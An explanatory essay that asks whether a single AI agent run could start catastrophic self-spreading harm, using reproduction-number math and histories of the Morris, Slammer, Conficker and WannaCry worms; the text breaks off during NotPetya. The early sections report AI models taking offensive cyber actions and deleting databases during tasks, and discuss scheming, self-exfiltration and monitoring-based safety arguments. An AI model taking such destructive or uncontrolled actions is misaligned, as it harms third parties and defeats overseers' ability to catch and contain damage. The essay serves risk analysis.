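# Self-spreading harm from a single AI agent run

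## The question and the basic arithmetic of spread

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages, moving money or operating other software. Most agents receive a task, act for minutes or days, and then stop. A *run* is the period from receiving the task to stopping. Many of a run's effects outlast it, and a few kinds can also grow afterwards with nobody steering them, as computer worms, spreading power failures and epidemics do. Could a single run start a process of that kind, and could the harm become catastrophic with no further purposeful action by the AI?

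### Does catastrophe need a goal that outlasts the run?

Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume a system that pursues one goal across many separate runs. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later, lists "beyond-episode goals" among the requirements for such scheming. (An episode is roughly the stretch of activity that training grades.) In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith illustrates the role of time with an agent that must fetch coffee within five minutes. If the agent cannot take over the world in five minutes, taking over the world would not help it get the coffee. A system able to seize power very fast could do so with only short-term goals, but Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to need a decent amount of patience.

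Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, draws a related distinction between coherent and context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model behaves like one broadly consistent agent with bad aims, even if it hides them most of the time. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only on certain inputs and may be safe on all others. Anthropic regards coherence as a sign of greater severity, partly because a model with bad aims everywhere is more likely to act on the best opportunities for harm, and partly because its small actions can add up, with a step in one context preparing a larger step in another. A model that misbehaves only on rare inputs could build up harm this way only if it controlled much of the input to later runs, or if the same triggers kept recurring. A rare trigger could also coincide with a good opportunity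 for a consequential act, though Anthropic expects this to happen rarely.

A self-propagating effect would make that coincidence matter much more. If one act can set off a process that grows on its own, the AI doesn't need a plan that spans several runs or cooperation from later copies of itself, and it may not need a harmful goal.

Self-spreading harm would also weaken one common safety argument. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic argues in its August 2026 risk report that a misaligned model would probably attempt a harmful action several times, that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt, and that the company could then limit the damage. Anthropic applies this argument only to reversible threats. For irreversible ones, it mainly considers a model that copies itself out of the company's control and a hidden deployment inside the company, both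 of which involve an AI that keeps acting. A process that needs only one attempt and that nobody can call back fits neither part of this analysis well. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since the context might be that the model has a lot to gain. Mowshowitz also notes that the threat model leaves out sloppy code and "honest mistakes", so it would not cover a worm released by accident.

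Researchers also disagree about which failures to expect from capable systems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error on a task came from variance (different mistakes on different attempts) and how much from bias (the same mistake every time). In several settings, the larger, more capable models were less consistent. The researchers therefore expect AI to cause occasional "industrial accidents" and consider the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal less likely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead attribute catastrophe to extraordinary competence. They prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective produces catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic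 AI Risks* (2025) takes a position between the two. In its scenario of sudden loss of control, a single agent must be competent enough to carry out a ruinous plan but need not intend the ruin.

An industrial accident becomes a catastrophe only if something in the surroundings amplifies it. Marklund and colleagues' result holds under their conditions, which may not be met in a world full of vulnerable computers, heavily loaded power lines and people without immunity. AI models have certainly taken harmful actions while pursuing only their assigned task. Anthropic described cyber incidents in which its models took offensive actions on the real internet. It called the actions misaligned but found that the models were trying to solve the assigned exercise throughout. It is still uncertain whether the harm from such actions would keep growing after the run ends.

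### The switch-off test

The *seeding act* is the action inside a run that starts a process able to spread by itself. What follows is a *self-propagating effect* if each unit of harm tends to cause further units without anyone directing it. The two can differ enormously in size, and the person or program responsible for the first may not want the second. Robert Tappan Morris, whose worm spread through the early internet in 1988, meant only to gauge the size of the network, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. (A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help.)

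The *switch-off test* checks whether a run was enough to cause the final harm by estimating how much of that harm would still occur if someone switched the agent off the moment the run ended. If an agent drains a little money from thousands of bank accounts every night, switching it off after the first night would prevent nearly all the later losses, so the harm depends on continued action. Switching off an agent that has released a worm and stopped would not prevent the later harm, because the worm does not need the agent. Some cases fall in between. For example, a worm might spread unaided for a week and then stall unless somebody updates it. Under the test, the run is then responsible for the first week's harm, and whoever updated the worm is responsible for the rest.

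AI programs that copy themselves complicate the test. Switching off the original leaves the copies running, so most of the harm may continue, but each copy is an AI agent still acting with a purpose. People can also complicate it. If a criminal gang finds code that an agent left behind and uses it to attack hospitals, the harm continues after the agent is switched off, but it is not self-propagating because the gang is directing it.

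A harm can pass the test without growing. If an agent deletes an archive that has no backup, switching the agent off restores nothing, but the loss is the same size a year later. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real AI incidents drawn from public sources, counts database deletions and an infrastructure outage among the more severe harms it found. It adds that misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may explain them better than any covert plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that duration is a poor measure of danger, since a long process can stay tightly constrained while one brief action has lasting consequences. That is correct, but a harm that lasts without growing will never be catastrophic unless it already is when the run ends, whereas a harm that grows can start with one infected laptop and become catastrophic later.

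### Copying, cascades and feedback loops

Harm can spread by *copying*, as computer worms and viruses do. Each new case needs a host, such as an unpatched computer or a person without immunity. Everything the process can still reach and affect is its *susceptible pool*. If the copies are accurate, the ten-thousandth infection can do as much damage as the first, even on another continent.

In a *cascade*, one part of a system fails and shifts its load or loss onto other parts, which then fail too if they have too little spare capacity. The failure spreads without anything copying itself. When a power line fails, its current moves to neighboring lines; when a bank defaults, its creditors take the loss. The outcome depends heavily on the state of the system before the first failure. A grid with ample reserves absorbs the loss of a line that would bring down a strained grid. A cascade cannot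 spread beyond the parts that share load or debts with one another.

A *feedback loop* is a process whose output causes more of that output. For example, falling share prices trigger automatic sales, which push prices lower and trigger more sales. The traders all respond to the same price rather than passing something from one to the next, so a loop can involve thousands of participants at once, and a single intervention, such as a halt in trading, can break it.

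Real events often combine these mechanisms. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a scenario in which millions or billions of AI agents each do exactly what their owners want, but their actions interact in ways nobody could predict, like a market crash that reaches beyond finance. The agent that acted first could be off for almost the whole event. By the switch-off test, it would have no continuing role, even though other AI agents would be spreading the harm.

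### When each case causes less than one more

The central quantity is the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes. A case can be an infected person, a compromised computer or a failed power line. In a market feedback loop, the equivalent is how many dollars of new selling each dollar of selling causes.

Start with one case and suppose R is below 1. The first case causes R new cases on average. Each of those causes R more, which makes R² in the next generation, then R³, and so on. The expected total, counting the first case, is

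1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

When R is 0.5, the expected total is 2 cases. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. A small change in R near 1 therefore changes the expected total a lot, even though every chain with R below 1 eventually dies out.

Epidemiologists call these "stuttering chains". *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* gives as examples Nipah virus and H5N1 bird flu, which people catch from animals and sometimes pass to each other, but not often enough to sustain an epidemic.

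The distribution of chain sizes is lopsided. Suppose the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent, individually unlikely events occur. At R = 0.9, about 41% of chains then end with the first case, and more than half end with one or two. A minority of long chains raises the average to 10. The standard deviation of chain size is 30, three times the average, so a record of many short chains is weak evidence that the next one will be short.

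If a run seeds s cases at once, and the chains do not interfere with each other, the expected total is s/(1 − R). An agent that planted a harmful file on 10,000 machines, with R at 0.9, would cause about 100,000 cases. Nine-tenths of the harm would come after the seeding, even though spread with R below 1 cannot sustain itself.

### When each case causes more than one

Above R = 1, each generation is on average larger than the last, and the sum grows without limit. Chance can still end an outbreak in its first days, when few individuals are infected, as *Predicting Rift Valley Fever Inter-epidemic Activities and Outbreak Patterns* points out. The first case may recover, or the first infected computer may crash, before passing anything on.

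The chance of dying out follows from one observation. A chain ends only if every chain started by its first case's direct successors also ends. Call the probability of ending q. If the first case causes two new ones, both of their chains must end, which has probability q²; with k new cases it is q to the power k. Averaging over all possible values of k gives an equation with q on both sides, and *Epidemiological Dynamics in Populations Structured by Neighbourhoods and Households* states the general rule that q is the smallest non-negative solution. With Poisson numbers of new cases the equation becomes

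q = exp(R(q − 1)).

For R = 1.5, the equation can be solved by repeated substitution. Substituting 0 for q on the right-hand side gives 0.22, the probability that the first case infects nobody. Substituting 0.22 gives 0.31, the probability that the chain has ended by the second generation. The next value is 0.36, and the sequence settles at about 0.42. A chain with R = 1.5 therefore has about a 42% chance of dying out and a 58% chance of taking off.

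*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* presents the formula epidemiologists commonly use, 1 − 1/R, which gives only a 33% chance of take-off for the same R. The formula comes from models in which how long a host stays infectious varies at random, so more cases end before infecting anyone.

| R | Chance of take-off, Poisson | Chance of take-off, 1 − 1/R | Generations needed to double |
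|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 0.6 |

Superspreading lowers the chance further. In many outbreaks, most cases infect nobody or one other person, while a few infect many. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* describes modeling this with a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter, k. A smaller k means more uneven spread. With R still at 1.5 but k at 0.1, the chance of take-off from one case drops from 58% to about 7%. The rare chains that survive tend to include a superspreader early on, and they grow fast.

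All of these figures are for a single starting case, but an agent's run may create many. With s independent starting cases, the spread fails to take off only if all s chains die out, which has probability q to the power s. At R = 1.5 with Poisson spread, five starting cases raise the chance of take-off from 58% to nearly 99%. Even the more cautious formula gives 87%. A biological accident may begin with one infected worker, but software can place the same file in a thousand locations within a minute, and with that many starting cases, early chance events have little effect on whether the spread takes off.

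### Speed and limits

Once a chain has taken off, its size multiplies by R each generation, and its doubling time is the generation length times ln 2/ln R. At R = 1.5, that is 1.7 generations. About twenty doublings turn one case into a million. For a disease with five-day generations, twenty doublings take nearly six months. For a program that needs ten seconds to find and infect its next host, they take less than six minutes. R is the same in both cases, but the program's shorter generations leave people no time to organize the kind of response that public health officials can mount against the disease.

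Growth slows as the susceptible pool shrinks, because more attempts to spread reach hosts that are already infected, immune or offline. If cases meet potential hosts at random, the effective reproduction number is the starting R times the share of the pool still susceptible. With a starting R of 1.5, it falls to 1 when a third of the pool is no longer susceptible. Each generation then has fewer new cases than the last, but infections continue until about 58% of the pool has been infected. This figure matches the Poisson chance of take-off because both come from the same equation. At a starting R of 2, the final share is about 80%. Defenders can end the spread sooner by patching machines, vaccinating people or disconnecting networks, each of which lowers R or removes hosts from the pool.

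These formulas suit copying best because they treat each chain as independent of the others. In cascades, the chains often interact. Two failed power lines may overload a third that would have survived the loss of either one, so R can rise as failures accumulate, and an estimate made from the first few will then be too low. The formulas have a similar weakness when applied to feedback loops, because the fraction of traders who sell in response to a 1% fall is a poor guide to how many will sell after a 10% fall.

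### Three thresholds for "catastrophic"

People use "catastrophic" for losses that differ by a factor of thousands, so the word needs a numerical threshold. The lowest of three useful thresholds comes from California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025). The law concerns the risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, the $1 billion refers to property damage or loss, and the harm must arise from a single incident. Whether a worm that spread through thousands of companies over a month would count as one incident is a legal question, but we can still use the figures to measure the size of the harm.

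The highest threshold is for a global catastrophe. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an essay collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, defines this as an event that causes at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). Damage of $100 billion is a convenient middle threshold because it is a hundred times the SB 53 figure and a hundredth of the global one, though it has no legal standing.

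A worm that costs its victims $1,000 per infected computer would pass the SB 53 threshold at a million computers and the $100 billion threshold at 100 million. With R at 0.9, the seeding act would have to plant about 100,000 copies to reach even the first threshold. With R at 1.5, a handful of copies would probably be enough, provided that at least 1.7 million vulnerable computers were within reach. No worm could reach the global threshold at $1,000 per computer, however fast it spread, because it would have to infect 10 billion computers, more than one for every person alive. It would need a far more damaging *payload*, the part of a worm that does something other than spread, such as deleting data or stopping a factory. At $100,000 per computer, it would have to infect 100 million. A disease that kills one in a hundred of the people it infects would pass the SB 53 threshold on deaths alone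 after a little over 5,000 cases, and the global threshold after a billion.

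## The Morris, Slammer and Conficker worms

Worms give the most direct evidence of what happens after someone releases a self-copying program, because researchers can read the code afterwards and estimate how many machines it reached.

### Morris and the one-in-seven rule

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell University when he released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers at universities, government agencies and military sites. Some say he wanted to gauge the size of the network, but according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. The court also found that he had designed the program to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

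In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), Eugene Spafford warned against guessing at Morris's motive. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, had fought the worm there and studied its code. The code contained nothing meant to damage computers, but also nothing to stop the worm from spreading, so Spafford thought it unlikely that Morris had meant it to stay small. The evidence is consistent with the view that Morris wanted the worm to spread widely but did not expect the harm it caused.

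The harm came from repeated infection. One copy of the worm was a minor burden on a computer, but many copies would slow it until it crashed. Morris had foreseen this, so he made each copy check whether another was already running on the same machine. If so, one of the two was supposed to exit. He also worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he made an exception. In the Second Circuit's account, the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported an existing copy. In Spafford's slightly different account, one copy in seven never checked and became "immortal". Under either account, about one repeat infection in seven added a copy that stayed.

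That ratio is harmless only if repeat infections are rare. Morris expected them to be, and he expected routine shutdowns, which happened every week or two, to clear any copies that built up. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. Each newly infected computer also tried to infect its neighbors, so repeat attempts increased as the worm spread. One computer in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 permanent copies on that computer days before the next routine shutdown.

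Copies also often failed to detect one another on a heavily loaded machine, and a copy that had agreed to exit first spent a long time guessing passwords. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) notes that the worm therefore became less able to limit itself as infections increased, and that a hundred or more copies could end up running on one machine. This created a feedback loop on each overloaded machine, in which extra copies slowed the machine, the slowdown made the checks fail, and more copies survived.

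### The first night and the cleanup

Spafford's chronology begins at about 5 p.m. Eastern time with a copy running at Cornell, possibly as a last test. At about 6 p.m. the worm was on a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the court, Morris had released it there to hide its origin. By 6:30 an infected computer in Pittsburgh had passed it to the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Stanford staff found it at 9, and it reached Berkeley just after 10. Before midnight it had also infected machines at Princeton, Maryland, Dartmouth, Utah and the Army's ballistics laboratory.

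Copies of the worm piled up quickly on the Utah machine. Within an hour of infection, its load average, roughly the number of programs waiting for a turn, rose to 100, when the normal figure at night for a machine of this kind was below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed shortly after midnight with a load of 68. The University of Pennsylvania had no infections despite 210 attempts over twelve hours, because none of the machines under attack was susceptible. The worm could infect only two families of computers, and only if they ran certain versions of the Unix operating system.

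When Morris saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he tried to stop it. He phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The warning took well over 24 hours to get through because the worm had overloaded so many machines and network links.

Other people worked out the remedies for themselves. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT captured copies of the worm and took them apart, and before 6 a.m. a Berkeley programmer had sent out a first repair. It closed only one of the worm's routes, and that afternoon Purdue staff found that repaired machines were catching the worm again. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which protected them from further infection but also cut them off from advice. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. By then Purdue had found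 a simple way to block infection, and Berkeley had posted repairs for all the software flaws the worm used. Most sites were clear of the worm by the evening of 4 November, though a few stray copies were still trying to infect machines in early December.

Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The press settled on 6,000. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) traces that figure to an estimate by someone at MIT that the worm had infected 10% of the machines there. Others reportedly applied that percentage to the whole internet, although other sites had different mixes of computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's 1991 account says less than 5% of machines were affected, while Spafford's later *A Failure to Learn from the Past* cites estimates of 5% to 10%, or 3,000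 to 6,000 machines.

The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher estimated total losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure seems too low, because GAO reports that two government laboratories alone estimated their losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time. Even the higher figure is a hundredth of SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

By the switch-off test, the release was enough to cause nearly all of this harm. Morris's case goes further than the test requires, because he tried to stop the worm and failed. He knew exactly how it worked and tried to send a warning within about ten hours, but the worm had clogged the channel he needed. An agent that noticed its own mistake after a similar release could face the same problem.

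### Slammer's first ten minutes

Administrators could fight the Morris worm because it took hours to cross the network, but Slammer, also called Sapphire, moved too quickly for that. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

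A machine infected with Slammer sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, also chose addresses at random, but it had to wait for each target to reply. The number of machines it had infected doubled about every 37 minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number infected with Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, during the first minute.

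The researchers estimated Slammer's spread by watching selected blocks of internet addresses. One block, at the University of Wisconsin, was otherwise unused, so almost any traffic arriving there was suspicious. Because the worm chose its targets at random, the traffic reaching a known share of all addresses indicated how much it was sending everywhere. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later account of the same work, reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes. The true number was higher, because mistakes in the worm's random number generator meant that many copies never sent anything to the observed addresses.

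A rough calculation from their other measurements gives a similar doubling time. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. Early on, the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, so it would have found a victim about every 14 seconds. Each victim then began sending copies too, so the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 10 seconds (14 × ln 2). The result would match the measured 8.5 seconds if there were about 88,000 vulnerable machines, which is consistent with the researchers' remark that Slammer may have infected considerably more than 75,000.

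If Slammer had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds. Moore and colleagues report that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so the growth must have slowed well before the end.

Part of the slowdown came from the shrinking pool of vulnerable machines. Growth in a fixed pool follows an S-shaped logistic curve. With Slammer's initial growth rate and a pool of 75,000 machines, that curve reaches 50% after about 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90% after about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The shrinking pool would therefore have delayed the worm by only about half a minute.

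Congestion was the larger limit on Slammer's spread, and it took effect before the worm ran out of machines to infect. If 75,000 copies had each kept trying 4,000 addresses a second, they would have made 300 million attempts a second. The measured rate peaked at just over 55 million after about three minutes, because copies were competing for the same network links and some networks had shut down under the load.

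The ten-minute figure is an upper limit. Moore and colleagues believe most infections happened in the first few minutes, but their monitors could detect an infected machine only when it contacted a monitored address. Their most accurate source, the Wisconsin block, also temporarily stopped recording about 2 minutes 40 seconds into the spread.

No human response could have kept pace with Slammer. At a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the number of infected machines would have grown about 130-fold in the minute an administrator might spend reading an alert. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. Conditions for blocking were close to ideal, because the traffic was easy to recognize and little important traffic resembled it. The blocking relieved the congestion, but it began long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

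Slammer did nothing except spread, yet it affected far more people than those who owned infected machines. A single infected server could fill the link connecting its whole organization to the internet, and the flood of traffic crashed network equipment. Bank of America lost part of its cash-machine network. In Bellevue, Washington, the data-entry terminals of the 911 emergency service failed. Airlines canceled flights, and there were reports of interference with elections. Slammer could infect only computers running vulnerable database software, which most of the people affected had probably never used.

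Fast worms also threaten smaller groups of computers. Before Slammer, security specialists did not worry much about worms that exploited software installed on fewer than 20,000 machines, because random attempts would rarely find one. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Self-spreading harm can therefore begin in fairly obscure software, although a small number of installations still limits the number of direct victims.

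The switch-off test gives its clearest result for Slammer. The worm had no function that needed its author after release, so nothing the author did afterwards affected the outcome. When the researchers published, nobody had identified the author or found the first infected machine.

### Conficker after its operators lost control

Slammer infected its victims within minutes. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, kept spreading for about two years and then took many more to decline. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analyzed almost six years of data on it in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. The worm exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. In late December 2008, its creators released a version that could also spread on USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker disabled Windows updates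 and popular antivirus programs, the tools most likely to remove it.

Unlike the other two worms, Conficker had operators who meant to keep using it. It turned infected computers into a *botnet*, a group of hijacked machines that take instructions remotely. Each day the machines looked for instructions at 250 newly generated internet addresses. The operators could reach the botnet by registering any one of these, so cutting them off meant blocking every one. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the organizations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which blocked all 250 addresses each day.

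The group made two small mistakes in March 2009, which the operators used to install a more resilient version on some of the machines. On 9 April that version received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Nearly a million people bought the software. Asghari and colleagues suspect that its makers paid the operators for each installation, so some sales may have come through other channels. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme, which had taken in $72 million.

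From April 2009 on, the operators had little to do with the worm, but it kept spreading. The Working Group had set up servers, known as a *sinkhole*, at the addresses where infected machines looked for instructions, and these servers logged every contact. Asghari and colleagues used the logs to trace infections in 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. Infections in the typical country peaked in the last weeks of 2010, about 20 months after the fake-antivirus episode.

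The researchers looked for an event that might have started the decline and found none. Microsoft had issued all the relevant patches by early 2009, and the arrests came after infections had begun to fall. They attribute the peak to the worm having reached nearly every unprotected machine available to it, although businesses may also have become better at preventing reinfection. On this explanation, Conficker saturated its targets as Slammer did, but over about two years instead of a few minutes.

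The number of infected machines fell very slowly, by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. The decline ranged from 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median rate, it would take almost 15 more years for the number to fall below a thousand. Nearly seven years after the worm first appeared, the internet-security company Farsight was still seeing more than 700,000 infected addresses, according to a post now on the website of DomainTools, which later bought Farsight.

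These totals are less certain than the rates of decline. Sinkhole logs record internet addresses, and the same computer may appear under many of them. German internet providers typically changed a customer's address every day, while Dutch customers could keep one for months. Many computers can also share one address, so Asghari and colleagues excluded India. Counting each address once would have given a total of 223 million infections in 2009 alone. The researchers instead averaged the number of addresses seen each hour, which misses computers that are switched off but allows fairer comparisons between countries and years.

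### Why the infections lasted

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centers to help people clean infected computers. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with such centers, including Germany, Japan and Australia, to countries without them and found no detectable difference in how fast Conficker disappeared. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, so the study doesn't show that organized cleanup fails when people consider a threat urgent.

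After adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, the researchers found that two other factors, a country's general level of digital development and its use of unlicensed software, accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infection levels. People with unlicensed copies often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their software. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions it could infect, which suggests that owners of infected machines were slower than average to replace them. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

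This helps explain the long tail. Attentive owners cleaned their machines early, leaving the owners who were least likely to act. Their computers were also exposed to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses infected by GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Matching addresses day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, lowered the overlap to 6%. That is still high given how few computers had either infection.

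By the switch-off test, only some of Conficker's harm depended on its operators after release. If they had vanished just after releasing the December 2008 version, the worm would probably still have spread for years, to most of the machines it eventually infected, since its numbers kept growing long after the operators had mostly lost contact. The fake antivirus sales, their main source of income, would not have happened, because they depended on a further instruction in April 2009.

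### Large reach, limited damage

These worms did little damage for how widely they spread, mainly because none of them destroyed data on the machines they infected. The Morris worm and Slammer did harm by overloading computers and networks, which could return to normal once people removed the worm or blocked its traffic. GAO found no permanent damage from the Morris worm. Conficker's operators made money from working computers and from owners who could still enter a card number, so destroying the machines would have cost them income. The Working Group cut the operators off from the infected machines before they could do much else.

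Nothing technical prevented the worms from doing more damage. Computer experts told GAO that a few changes to the Morris worm could have made it erase files or alter them unnoticed for weeks. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who studied Slammer, said in remarks published by SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

The number of vulnerable computers would still have mattered. To cause $1 billion in damage, a destructive version of the Morris worm would have had to cost its victims an average of about $167,000 for each of 6,000 computers, which is implausible for most of them. For Slammer's 75,000 machines, the average would be about $13,000, which a business could easily lose if it lost a database that had no backup. For the million machines that still carried Conficker after six years, it would be only $1,000. In 2017, two other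 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, made their victims' data unusable.

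## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

Administrators relieved most of the trouble from Slammer by blocking its traffic. Blocking could prevent new WannaCry and NotPetya infections, but it did not restore victims' files.

### A leaked exploit

Both worms relied on EternalBlue, a hacking tool built by the US National Security Agency (NSA). It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files, and it could take control of another computer across a network without anyone there opening a file or clicking a link. The NSA had found the flaw and kept it secret for about five years. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, according to Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world*, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of hacking tools that included EternalBlue. WannaCry appeared four weeks later, and NotPetya followed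 on 27 June.

WannaCry was *ransomware*, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. According to *WannaCry* (2017), which the security company Kryptos Logic published two weeks after the outbreak, the program began as modest ransomware and became a worm only when someone added the NSA's tool. The US government later blamed North Korea.

### The National Health Service

WannaCry began spreading at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The best-documented victim is England's National Health Service (NHS), whose hospitals belong to regional bodies called trusts. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of England's 236 trusts and at 603 other NHS organizations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices.

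Another 46 trusts, more than the worm had infected, reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time. Others depended on records or test results from a trust that had gone offline.

NHS England counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the true total at 19,494. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS organizations reported no cases of harm to patients, and none of them paid the ransom.

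Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7 and lacked a patch that had been available for two months. NHS Digital, the service's IT agency, had sent alerts about the patch in March and April but had no power to make trusts install it. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. During the attack, many organizations could not exchange email with national bodies, so staff shared information over WhatsApp. NHS England did not take formal charge of the response until 6:45 p.m. By then WannaCry had stopped locking new machines for a reason unrelated to the NHS.

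### The kill switch

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, had stopped WannaCry that afternoon without knowing it. He described the day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), published under his pseudonym, MalwareTech. Hutchins came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m., obtained a copy of the worm and ran it on an isolated test machine. He noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered the address, for £8.50 according to TechCentral. Like the Conficker Working Group, Hutchins routinely took over addresses where infected computers look for instructions, and he had registered several thousand in the previous year.

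WannaCry tried to reach this address before doing anything else, and it encrypted files and spread only if it got no response. About seven hours into the outbreak, Hutchins's server began responding, and from then on new copies shut down as soon as they started.

Hutchins took several hours to learn what registering the address had done. A colleague examined the code and told him that the registration had caused the encryption. Another researcher then posted that the registration had prevented it. Hutchins confirmed this by running the worm once with the address reachable and once without. It encrypted his test machine only when the address was unreachable.

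Hutchins believes the makers meant the check to frustrate analysts. Some test environments answer requests for any address, even one that doesn't exist, so an answer would indicate that somebody was studying the worm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions two other possibilities: the makers wanted some control over the spread, or the worm escaped before it was finished. Kryptos Logic objects to calling the rescue an accident, since looking for unregistered addresses was Hutchins's job. That is a fair description of the registration, but registering the address would not have stopped the worm if the makers had left the check out.

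The kill switch worked only while copies of the worm could reach the server. Attackers repeatedly tried to knock the server offline by flooding it with traffic. Some internet providers may also have blocked its address, apparently unaware that this would let the worm resume encrypting files on their customers' machines.

Evidence from the NHS suggests that the hours before the kill switch took effect mattered a lot. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes the worm reached early in the day. The National Audit Office also lists 21 trusts whose computers contacted the kill switch's web address but stayed usable. Some of these computers were probably infected after the kill switch had made the worm harmless, but others may have contacted the address because security staff were checking it.

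Kryptos Logic estimates that the worm encrypted files on a few hundred thousand systems before the registration and reached another 2 to 3 million in the following two weeks without harming them. The company estimates that the registration prevented 14 to 16 million infections, including repeat infections of the same machines. By December, according to Kryptos Logic's end-of-year *WannaCry* (2017), the server had received about 900 million contacts, and the monthly number was still rising. These are infection attempts rather than separate machines, since one unpatched computer can be infected repeatedly. Infections continued partly because companies were setting up new computers from old copies of Windows, and these computers caught the worm before they could install updates. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* reports that WannaCry was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years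 after the outbreak.

After releasing WannaCry, its makers contributed nothing to its spread or the damage it did. They needed to stay involved only to collect the ransoms, which came to less than $100,000. By the switch-off test, the release alone was enough to cause nearly all of the harm.

### NotPetya leaves Ukraine

NotPetya came from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and mainly targeted Ukraine. The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a program for filing tax returns. About a million businesses used it, or 80% of those in the country, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The attackers broke into the small company that made the program and tampered with its software updates. When customers installed these routine updates, they also installed a backdoor for the attackers.

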